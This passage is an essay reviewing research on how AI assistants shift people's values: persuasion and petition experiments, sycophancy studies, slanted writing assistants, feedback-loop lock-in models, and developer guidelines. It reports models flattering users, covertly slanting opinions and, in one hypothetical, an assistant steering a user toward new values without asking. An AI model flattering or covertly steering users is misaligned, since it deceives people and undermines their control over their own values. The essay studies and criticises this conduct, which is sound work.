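The remaining 4.6 points matter because a model can mislead with true statements. Telling a model to be accurate therefore helps, but it does not guarantee a fair picture.

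Newer models differed widely. Without an accuracy instruction, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build models that resist instructions to raise belief, though most of those tested did not.

An accuracy rule would do less to protect values, since fact-checking can't settle whether Maya should care more about strangers than about her savings. A model could say only true things and still push her toward saving by describing only the pleasures of thrift.

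### Getting people to act

A person can also act differently without any change in her values. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

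The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, whereas it changed opinions mainly among those who did not. Much of its effect was therefore to get people to act on views they already held. Likewise, an AI that persuades Maya to donate tonight may have changed only how well she lives up to a value she already has.

### How long the changes last

A value is a lasting concern, so an effect that soon disappears is hardly a change of values. Most of the effects shrank a good deal:

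| Experiment | What changed | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Policy opinions | Full effect | 36–42% of it left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Policy opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| The same project | Donations to charity | 21 pence of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
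| Velez and colleagues, earlier trial | Views of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |

Given this, it is odd that the moral ratings in Hong Kong moved further over two weeks. Regression to the mean seems the likelier explanation, though five-minute chats may have a more lasting effect on moral verdicts than longer chats have on policy opinions.

Most of these figures come from one or two conversations, whereas someone might have hundreds with a companion program. The effect of hidden remarks about basic income showed no clear sign of growing over eight weeks, but the remarks were brief and rare. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the effect of the hidden remarks was so small.

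### What people keep once they know

The researchers asked participants whether they liked the AI, trusted it, learned from it or found it biased. They do not report asking whether participants endorsed the change in their views or the way it came about. Good ratings cannot replace those questions, because people rated the case for a conspiracy highly.

Costello and colleagues came closest to asking such a question at the end of their conspiracy experiments. They told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their new doubts, which rested on better evidence.

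This resembles Christman's later test, which depends on how a person would respond to a value if she had an adequate account of how she acquired it. The match is inexact because the second AI both revealed the deception and rebutted the claims, and either could have changed people's minds. With moral verdicts, researchers could separate the two by telling participants which way the chatbot had been pushing, showing them the considerations it had left out, and asking for a new rating after each step. Someone who kept her more lenient view of the manager after both steps could fairly call it her own.

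## How ordinary use of AI shifts values when nobody intends it

In the persuasion experiments, somebody usually told the AI which way to push people's views. Ordinary use might change people's values too, even though most users only want help with an email or a decision and the company that provides the AI only wants them to be satisfied.

Suppose the lawyer asks an assistant whether to accept a promotion that would leave no time for legal aid. The assistant mentions the salary first and her old clients fourth, and tells her that she has earned the promotion. An hour later she asks it to decide for her. She then tells her husband that she is "investing in herself", a phrase she got from the assistant. Nobody was trying to make her more ambitious, but each of these steps could help her drift that way.

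### The considerations a model raises

Even a model that never recommends anything mentions some considerations and leaves out others. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Rahman and colleagues, tested whether talking to such a model shifts people's priorities. Two hundred American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set the poster's own interests against ties to other people. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy.

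Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think and not to make recommendations, and the instructions did not name any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well short descriptions of people matched their own character. Some descriptions expressed personal values, such as success and independence, and others expressed social ones, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition. Each participant's score was their average rating for the personal values minus their average for the social ones. Participants started at about −0.4, which is the score of someone who averages 4.0 on the personal values and 4.4 on the social ones.

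People who talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who read the summary, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This would move someone in the middle of a line of 100 people past about 14 to 20 others. The three models had similar effects. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

Participants mainly gave higher ratings to success and influence, so other people's interests counted for relatively less. They did not say they cared much less about other people. How much they liked the model did not predict how far their values shifted.

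Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualism of the Western societies whose values they tend to express. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it. The conversations took longer than reading the summary, and no group discussed the dilemma with another person, so perhaps any long conversation about what a stranger should do makes his ambitions more prominent.

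### Whether a fading shift can add up to drift

Caring more about success for a few minutes is not a change of values, but the shift comes while the person is making a decision that may last. If the lawyer accepts the promotion that evening, she will spend years among colleagues who admire promotions. Her values may then drift under their influence, and a later survey would not show the assistant's part in it.

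She might also consult the assistant about every close decision. Suppose she would put her clients first in 12 of 20 such decisions on her own, but in only 9 with its help. Even if her priorities returned to normal after each conversation, she would still lead a more ambitious life. People partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so she might eventually conclude that ambition matters to her more than she had thought.

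Nobody has tested whether repeated use strengthens the effect or whether people get used to the assistant and respond less. The participants were also advising strangers. Someone deciding about her own life might be harder to sway, or might talk to the assistant for much longer.

### Agreement that users reward

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases.

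In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so flattery may work partly by leaving considerations out. In related experiments, which used imagined conflicts, flattery had much the same effect whether the tone was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply.

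The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery. If people would have scored 4.7 without any conversation, then scores of 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism would mean that each moved them by half a point. If they would have scored 5.2 anyway, the criticism caused the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral condition hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval.

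A woman who decides after a quarrel that her sister owes her an apology has formed an opinion about that quarrel, not a new value. She may care about fairness as much as ever. The risk to her values is that she seldom hears how she has fallen short of them, as happened to Maya with the companion program.

Participants in these experiments rated the flattering replies more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so training on people's ratings may encourage flattery. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ratings capture satisfaction in the moment and miss slower effects on people's judgment and relationships. The paper reviews other research and does not measure how much the ratings contribute.

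Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favors replies that take over a user's judgment. A preference model is a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and it supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies did so about as often as replies picked at random, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage the fault.

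### Handing over one's judgments

People also ask AI to make moral judgments for them. Sharma and colleagues had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make inauthentic value judgments, or act in ways that do not fit her values.

A value judgment is inauthentic, in their sense, if it is untrue to the person's own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts, but the assistant might press her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first.

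The potential for such judgments counted as severe if a user systematically left moral questions to the AI, for instance by saying she trusted only its ethical guidance. This happened in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 such conversations daily.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users typically asked whether they were wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and seldom questioned the assistant's confident verdict. In a separate sample, users rated the riskier conversations higher than average.

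The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk of harm even if the doctor never misuses it. They could identify actual harm only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as regret.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such cases, in which a person's actions did not fit their values, made up about 0.018% of conversations. In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user had clearly made an inauthentic value judgment. They warn that such judgments may still have occurred, because people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing.

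### The self that the definition assumes

Sharma and colleagues think that each person must discover her own values. They draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. Their definition compares a person's judgments with her values, which it assumes she already has and can sense. Because it does not examine where those values came from, JoJo, the dictator's son, would pass its test if he had his facts right, since his cruelty matches his values.

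The definition is therefore poor at detecting drift. If an assistant keeps stressing ambition, the lawyer's judgments may be untrue to her values in the first year. By the fifth year, her values may have changed to match those judgments, so a researcher using this definition would count the same judgments as authentic and conclude that things had improved.

Growth raises a similar problem. When Maya first suspects that she owes strangers more than she gives, that judgment does not fit her settled values. A defender of the definition could say she is discovering a deeper value she had all along, but would then need a way to tell discovery from pressure.

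### Borrowed words

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's written advice resembled their own conversation with the model more than it resembled someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Participants borrowed single words and ideas more than whole phrases. How much they borrowed did not explain how far their values shifted, so the experiment does not show that borrowing words changes values.

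Experiments with writing assistants, which suggest text as people type, give stronger evidence about opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the study had more than 1,500 participants, and that those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

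*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 participants. In the first experiment, suggestions favouring standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. The second experiment compared people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking with those they had given weeks earlier. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced.

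*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this might happen because people writing with an assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead assess and develop the ones on the screen. Someone who would have opened an essay on testing by describing her worst exam instead starts with whatever the assistant offers. Afterwards she may infer her opinion from what she has written, adjust it to avoid inconsistency, or find the assistant's points easier to recall. Williams-Ceci's experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations.

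Telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked better, but they also rebutted the false claims. It is unclear whether the writers would pass Christman's later test, because they may have considered the slant and accepted their new opinion anyway, or they may not have believed that the slant had affected them.

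The researchers built the slant in deliberately and measured only short-term effects on opinions. Their results show what a slanted assistant can do, but they don't show how slanted ordinary assistants are. An ordinary assistant could still pick up an unintended slant from slanted text it learned from.

Writing assistants may also affect people who never use them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help changes how readers see writers and their opinions. If an assistant made Maya's friends sound keener on charity than they are, she might conform to a norm that few of them held.

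### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Developers train new models partly on people's writing and their ratings of replies, both of which earlier models may have influenced. Any slant could therefore pass back and forth between models and people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgments more biased. However, values may not shift in the same way as judgments of faces.

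*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench one set of beliefs or values until the alternatives nearly vanish. In its mathematical model, each user gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and also consults an AI that learns from all the users. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views. They therefore count those views twice and become more confident, and the AI learns from their increased confidence.

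The result depends on the number of people, *N* − 1, the weight λ₁ that the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives the AI's. Each trip round the loop multiplies the echo of earlier beliefs by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, this number is 0.25, so the echo fades and new evidence prevails. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, and the echo soon outweighs new evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief settles on the correct answer if and only if the number is at most 1.

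The proof does not establish how far from the correct answer the group will end up, and it could be quite close. Having millions of users does not necessarily push the number above 1, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The users in the model also never realise that the AI is repeating their own views back to them. As with Condorcet's majorities, an anti-realist would have to take "correct" to mean what people would accept after reflection.

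Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. Each person repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people might be more stubborn.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the moral, political and religious concepts from users' messages, placed them in a tree of related concepts, and scored their diversity from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). For example, if the tree held a million concepts and any two concepts that users mentioned shared a branch of 1,000 concepts, the score would be 0.5.

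Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why diversity dropped after the updates. Their measure tracks which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A man who used to ask about abortion, prayer and taxes, and now asks only about taxes, lowers the score even if his values have not changed. The data therefore do not show that lock-in is happening, though the model shows how it could.

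A measure of diversity could also miss a real change in values. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities moved in the same direction, but their top priorities did not become detectably more alike. If everyone in a society became somewhat more ambitious, people might end up caring less about the poor even though their values varied as much as before.

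## Whether AI persuasion can fulfil a wish to grow

People who want to grow may ask an AI to change them. Suppose Maya gives up her companion program and starts using an ordinary assistant. She sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and in January she asks the assistant to argue against that view. In February, after snapping at her elderly father again, she types, "Make me more patient, and don't tell me how." In March she asks for nothing, but the assistant predicts that she would later thank it for making her care less about money, so it begins to steer their conversations that way.

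### What the theories allow

| Test | Arguments about meat | Patience by unknown means | Uninvited change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman 1991: no resistance to the process | Allowed | Only if she would accept the methods if she knew them | Only if she would not have resisted |
| Christman 2009: no alienation from the value | Allowed | Allowed if she would still want to be patient after learning the methods | Allowed on the same condition |
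| Mele: no bypassing that she cannot undo | Allowed | Allowed, because she arranged it | Allowed if she can shed the new value |
| Oshana: power over her own life | Allowed | Doubtful, since she cannot refuse a method she does not know about | Not allowed |
| Wolf and Knutzen: seeing good reasons | Allowed if the arguments help her see them | Only if she can tell when patience is called for | Allowed if it helps her see them |
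| Her earlier wishes about change | Allowed | Allowed unless a method conflicts with her other wishes | Only if those wishes cover uninvited help |
| Carroll's veto for every possible self | Forbidden if any self prefers inaction | The same | The same |

The request for arguments passes nearly every test because Maya can see what the assistant is doing and can answer back. The case will be one-sided, as she asked. But she did not ask to be converted, and may only want to know whether her view holds up against the arguments. An assistant that invented facts, or brought up slaughterhouses whenever she planned dinner, would not be doing what she asked.

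The theories disagree more about patience. Mele has little to object to, since Maya arranged the change herself. Under Christman's 1991 conditions, the answer depends on what the assistant does. For example, it might let Maya falsely believe that her father has only months to live. That could well make her patient, but she would be horrified to find out.

Harman's examples showed that expecting to be glad of a change is a poor reason to accept it, especially when the change itself produces the gladness. This applies to the uninvited change, and the assistant could ask Maya before trying to make it. If it expects her to agree, asking takes almost no effort, and if it expects her to refuse, going ahead without asking overrides an objection it foresees.

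Uninvited influence is not always wrong. A friend might tell Maya, unasked, that she has become hard on her father. He says so openly, and she can tell him to mind his own business.

### What people already pay for

People hire teachers, therapists and coaches to change them, often without knowing the methods involved or exactly what they will end up caring about. Anyone who accepts this but objects to an AI doing the same work needs a reason for treating the two differently.

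The best human model may be *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling for people who want to drink less, stop smoking or exercise more. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying reasons. He might ask Maya what her visits are like when they go well, and repeat back what she says about wanting to know her father better, rather than tell her that patience is a virtue. Practitioners call statements in favour of a change "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk". *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of the method's use by vets, explains the premise that people are more likely to change when they put their own reasons into words.

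Motivational interviewing works modestly well. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* cites an analysis of 119 studies in which it beat alternative treatments by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move someone from 50th to about 41st in a ranking of 100 people. Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined 97 trials with 27,811 participants in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*. Programmes that included the method added the equivalent of about 1,323 steps a day, though the researchers had low confidence in this figure. They found no evidence that these programmes did better than equally intensive ones without it, so much of the benefit may come from regular attention. They also found no evidence of a benefit after a year.

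It is also unclear whether hearing one's own reasons is what helps. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* describes a meta-analysis in which the amount of change talk did not predict behaviour, but its share of the conversation did. According to *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, a lack of sustain talk (arguing against change) predicts good results more reliably than plenty of change talk. Perhaps people who argue against changing were less willing to change from the start. The meta-analysis did find that advising and confronting clients was associated with more sustain talk, which is a reason for an assistant not to lecture Maya.

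Motivational interviewing is not entirely neutral, because the counsellor hopes to hear one kind of statement more than the other. The chatbot that shifted moral ratings in Hong Kong also worked mostly by asking questions. But a client seeking help for her drinking can at least tell which way her counsellor hopes she will move.

### Whether change of one's own lasts longer

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, distinguishes doing something willingly from doing it under pressure, including pressure from one's own guilt. According to the theory, lasting change depends on meeting three basic needs, for autonomy, competence and connection with others. If that is right, an assistant that helps Maya find her own reasons should also produce more lasting change than one that shames her.

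The exercise trials offer little support for this prediction. Motivational interviewing is supposed to strengthen willing motivation, yet its effects faded within a year or so. The theory could still be right, because some clients may never have come to see the change as their own. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that a smoker can talk about quitting because he feels guilty. A counsellor, or an assistant reading a transcript, could easily mistake this for a willing decision. A better test would be to ask people why they are changing and compare how long the change lasts in those who are willing and those who feel guilty.

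### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would help people live up to their own principles. Someone who cares about animals but has no time to investigate farms could ask it where to eat. If users could not state their principles, it would question them and work out rules from their answers. Catholics and utilitarians could choose different versions, but every version would have basic filters to block advice such as to kill or steal.

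The adviser could also lead people to revise their principles. If Maya told it she wanted to do as much good as possible, it might advise her to give away half her income. She could then give more than she had planned, settle on a third of her income, or decide she did not hold that principle after all. Giubilini and Savulescu say it would ideally become an adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. She can accept the advice without understanding how it follows from her values, so if the software broke down, she might judge no better than before. They propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, which would mainly ask questions. It would ask Maya why she thinks eating meat is fine, what she means by "natural", and whether two of her claims contradict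 each other. Maya would start the discussion and make the final judgement herself.

This assistant would correct her as well as question her. One suggested question is "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" It would also warn her when she was too tired to think well. Lara and Deckers expect it to influence people more than human advisers do, partly because people trust software whose personality resembles their own. This is worrying because such trust would make bad arguments more persuasive as well as good ones.

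### How people use moral advice

Whether such advisers help people grow depends on what users do with the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). In one, a man promises to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. In their first study, 189 people found the same advice about equally persuasive whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

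In the last study by Landes and colleagues, 663 people received advice to choose the selfish option. The advice came with sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points out of 100 towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons moved them no further, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough. They find this troubling because weighing reasons can help someone grow morally, while deferring can hold her back.

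The experiment may make people look more passive than they are. The version without reasons restated the dilemma instead, including both prices, so participants may have supplied the obvious reason themselves, that $300 is better than $200. The study also measured opinions about what someone should do, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when people had real incentives.

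Socratic dialogue has had some success. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), an AI explained intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, to half of 400 participants and then questioned them about it. The other half had an unrelated conversation. The first group's humility scores rose by about 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the second.

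This matters for growth because a humbler person should find it easier to correct her other values. But the scores came from a questionnaire, and people who have just learned in conversation what humility is also know which answers sound humble. Evidence that they later changed their minds more readily when they were wrong would be more convincing.

In *Beyond argumentation*, an AI that prompted people to set out arguments for their positions made extreme views on one gun-policy question more moderate. Becoming more moderate is not necessarily growth either, because an extreme position can be right, as support for the immediate abolition of slavery was in 1780.

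### Agreeing to a direction

The most direct objection to relying on Maya's February request is that she agreed to become patient, but not to every method that might make her so. Likewise, a man who asks a surgeon to end his back pain has not agreed to every operation that might end it.

Part of the answer is that people can agree to a kind of method without knowing the details. Suppose the assistant will message Maya at unexpected moments to ask how her father might see things. She can know this plan in advance without spoiling the exercise, as long as she doesn't know the times. When people say "don't tell me how", they may often mean little more than "don't tell me when". Maya could also rule out lies and anything that would cut her off from her friends, and ask for a full account afterwards.

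But telling people about an influence does not necessarily protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. So Maya's informed consent may give the assistant permission without making her harder to mislead.

Asking her again each month helps less than it seems, because the later answers come from someone the assistant has already influenced. It would be safer to agree on an end date in February and have a friend look at the results. The objection counts much more against an open-ended request than against a month of unexpected messages with these limits.

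### One adviser for millions

A bad coach misleads a few dozen clients, but a popular assistant could mislead millions in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask a different friend about eating meat, and one friend in ten relies on a bad argument. About 100 people will hear it, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 ask the same assistant, and it has a one-in-ten chance of relying on that argument, the expected number who hear it is still 100. But either nobody hears it or everybody does, and if everybody does, hardly anyone is left to correct them.

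Giubilini and Savulescu's separate versions of an AI adviser for different outlooks would keep some variety among users, but Lara and Deckers doubt that users would then question the outlook they had chosen. Socratic questions should lead to more varied results than verdicts, since they start from what each person already thinks. But an assistant that always asked about personal happiness before duty could push everyone the same way. Some philosophers suggest offering several assistants, each trained in a different moral tradition, so that users hear real disagreement.

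An assistant can also expose someone to a wider range of views. In a village where everyone agrees about meat, it may be the only one to argue the other side. The danger is greatest where people would otherwise have consulted many different advisers, and Maya cannot detect it from her own conversations, even if they are all fair. This objection can therefore be only partly answered, and consent does not help, because the loss falls on society as a whole.

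### Doing the work oneself

Perhaps an AI cannot make Maya grow at all, because part of growing is working things out for oneself. Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral decisions to machines become worse at making them. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do better than human teaching only if it aimed to build people's ability to decide for themselves.

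The objection is strong where the goal is understanding. If Maya gives up beef because the assistant told her to, rather than because she followed the arguments, she will not know what to think about fish, leather or a farm that treats its cows well.

It seems weaker for patience, which is partly a matter of temperament. Nobody thinks a woman's patience is fake because a good night's sleep made it easier. But she still needs judgment to use it well. If the assistant had simply made Maya placid, she might be kind to her father, but she might also wait politely for a builder who had taken her deposit and disappeared.

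Effort alone does not make a change valuable, and help does not have to replace effort. A piano teacher chooses the pieces and points out the mistakes, but the pupil still has to practise. An assistant could help Maya in the same way by asking what set her off on Sunday and letting her find the answer. The objection applies only to help that does her thinking for her, though users may well prefer that kind because it is easier.

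### What people say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an earlier survey that asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. By their count, 265 people (18%) opposed AI that tries to influence users, and only 12 favoured it. Some opponents wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others wanted it to be neutral or unbiased.

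The count therefore mixes people who dislike being influenced with people who dislike biased answers, and the second group might be happy with a fair attempt to persuade them. The count also doesn't show that the other 82% accept influence, since the survey did not ask about it directly and the answers averaged only 40 words. The figure of 12 in favour may also be too low. One person wanted AI to encourage people "to care about others and all life", an answer that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss under friendliness.

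In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 British and American users reported fairly high trust in AI for information but were more sceptical about using it for advice. Their scepticism may not protect them much, because participants in the laptop study trusted the philosopher more than ChatGPT but followed the advice of both equally.

Respondents in the 75-country survey often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it may do on request. For example, one thought it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". People who make the same distinction about influence could object to what Maya's assistant did in March and still want to make the request she made in January.

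## Which processes of value change an AI should protect

An assistant that never sets out to persuade anyone can still affect what people care about, because they bring it decisions all day. Its designers therefore have to choose what it should protect while it helps. The theories of value change suggest five candidates:

| What to protect | Who would favour it | What it mainly rules out |
|---|---|---|
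| Present values, against undisclosed change | Christman (1991), Susser and colleagues, Garnett | Secret steering |
| The capacity to reflect | Wolf, Knutzen, Weimer, Lara and Deckers | Flattery, and doing people's thinking for them |
| The means to leave, turn back and hear other voices | Oshana, Stoljar, Ammann | Isolation, and steps people cannot undo |
| A society's dissent and variety | Anderson, Qiu and colleagues | Pushing millions of users the same way |
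| The freedom to change | Ammann, following Mill | Holding people to an old picture of themselves |

### Ruth's evenings with an assistant

Ruth is thirty-one and is leaving the strict religious community she grew up in. She has rented a room in the city and found a job in a bakery. Her parents and sister still belong to the community, whose members are supposed to avoid anyone who leaves. Every evening she asks an AI assistant a question, such as how to open a bank account, whether to go to her sister's wedding, or whether it is wrong that she has stopped praying.

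Ruth still believes that children owe their parents obedience. An assistant that protects her present values against undisclosed change may question this belief openly, for instance by asking whether it still applies to her at thirty-one. It must not secretly wear the belief down through tactics such as bringing up her father whenever she mentions a headache. This is a modest demand, but Ruth's present values are hard to identify because she misses praying on Monday and is relieved on Thursday to have stopped.

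The assistant has to do more to protect Ruth's capacity to reflect. She grew up taking every moral question to an elder, and she could easily start treating the assistant as the same kind of authority, as some of the Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues seem to have done. If she asks whether she is allowed to go to the cinema, the assistant can tell her that no law forbids it and then ask what she thinks. It should also give her facts that her school left out, so that she can weigh them.

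To leave, Ruth mostly needs practical things: the bank account, a lease in her own name, perhaps a lawyer. To hear other views, she needs people to talk to besides the assistant, such as former members, her colleagues at the bakery and the sister who still writes to her. She also needs a way back, so the assistant should point out when she is about to close one off.

An assistant has to do little in any single conversation to protect a society's variety of outlooks. But if a thousand people leave such communities and all consult the same assistant, they may end up with the same secular, career-minded outlook. Developers could detect this only by looking at conversations with many users.

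A person's freedom to change depends partly on what the assistant remembers about them. In her first month, Ruth asked for recipes that followed the community's food rules and for answers that took God's existence for granted. If the assistant treats these requests as permanent, it will keep giving her recipes and answers that fit the life she is trying to leave.

### Where the candidates conflict

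One night Ruth writes to her parents that she never wants to see them again, and asks the assistant to improve the letter. Her freedom to change seems to favour helping her send it, but waiting would keep it possible for her to return to them. The conflict is mild because a night's delay would do her little harm. But if she had until midnight to accept a room and was afraid of what her father would say, an assistant that always recommended waiting until morning would protect her reflection while undermining her means to leave.

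A harder conflict arises if Ruth wants to go back. Suppose that in January she asks the assistant to remind her how unhappy she was if she ever thinks of returning, and in September she is lonely and does. She made the request for exactly this situation, but her freedom to change also includes changing back. The assistant should probably show her the request, ask what is different now, and then help with whatever she decides. If it kept arguing every evening, it would be treating her much as the elders did when she left.

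Preserving variety can conflict with Ruth's own interests, because a strict community adds to a society's variety and shrinks whenever somebody leaves. That is no good reason for the assistant to discourage her from leaving, since she doesn't owe the rest of society an unusual life. But the value of variety is a reason for an assistant not to treat every believer as someone who needs rescuing.

When the candidates conflict, Ruth's capacity to reflect and her access to other people seem to deserve priority, because she can use them to repair failures in the others. If the assistant has quietly made her more ambitious, her sister may notice, and Ruth may be able to take the remark seriously. If she has lost both her judgment and contact with her sister, her values are safe only as long as the assistant behaves well.

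### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and behaviour it wants. According to this document, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and assume that they are intelligent enough to judge their own good. It should also consider their long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

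The constitution prohibits Claude from using techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude.

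OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a fixed principle that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The fixed principles stayed the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

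The new version addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. Mowshowitz quotes its example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI thus uses something like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition to raise questions for the user, who still makes the decision. That seems the right way to handle Ruth's letter.

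The rules on memory also suit Ruth's case. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, explains that under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. The model should therefore not treat Ruth's recipes from her first month as a lasting preference. It should also keep private information out of messages where it does not belong, so an email to Ruth's mother should not reveal Ruth's doubts about God.

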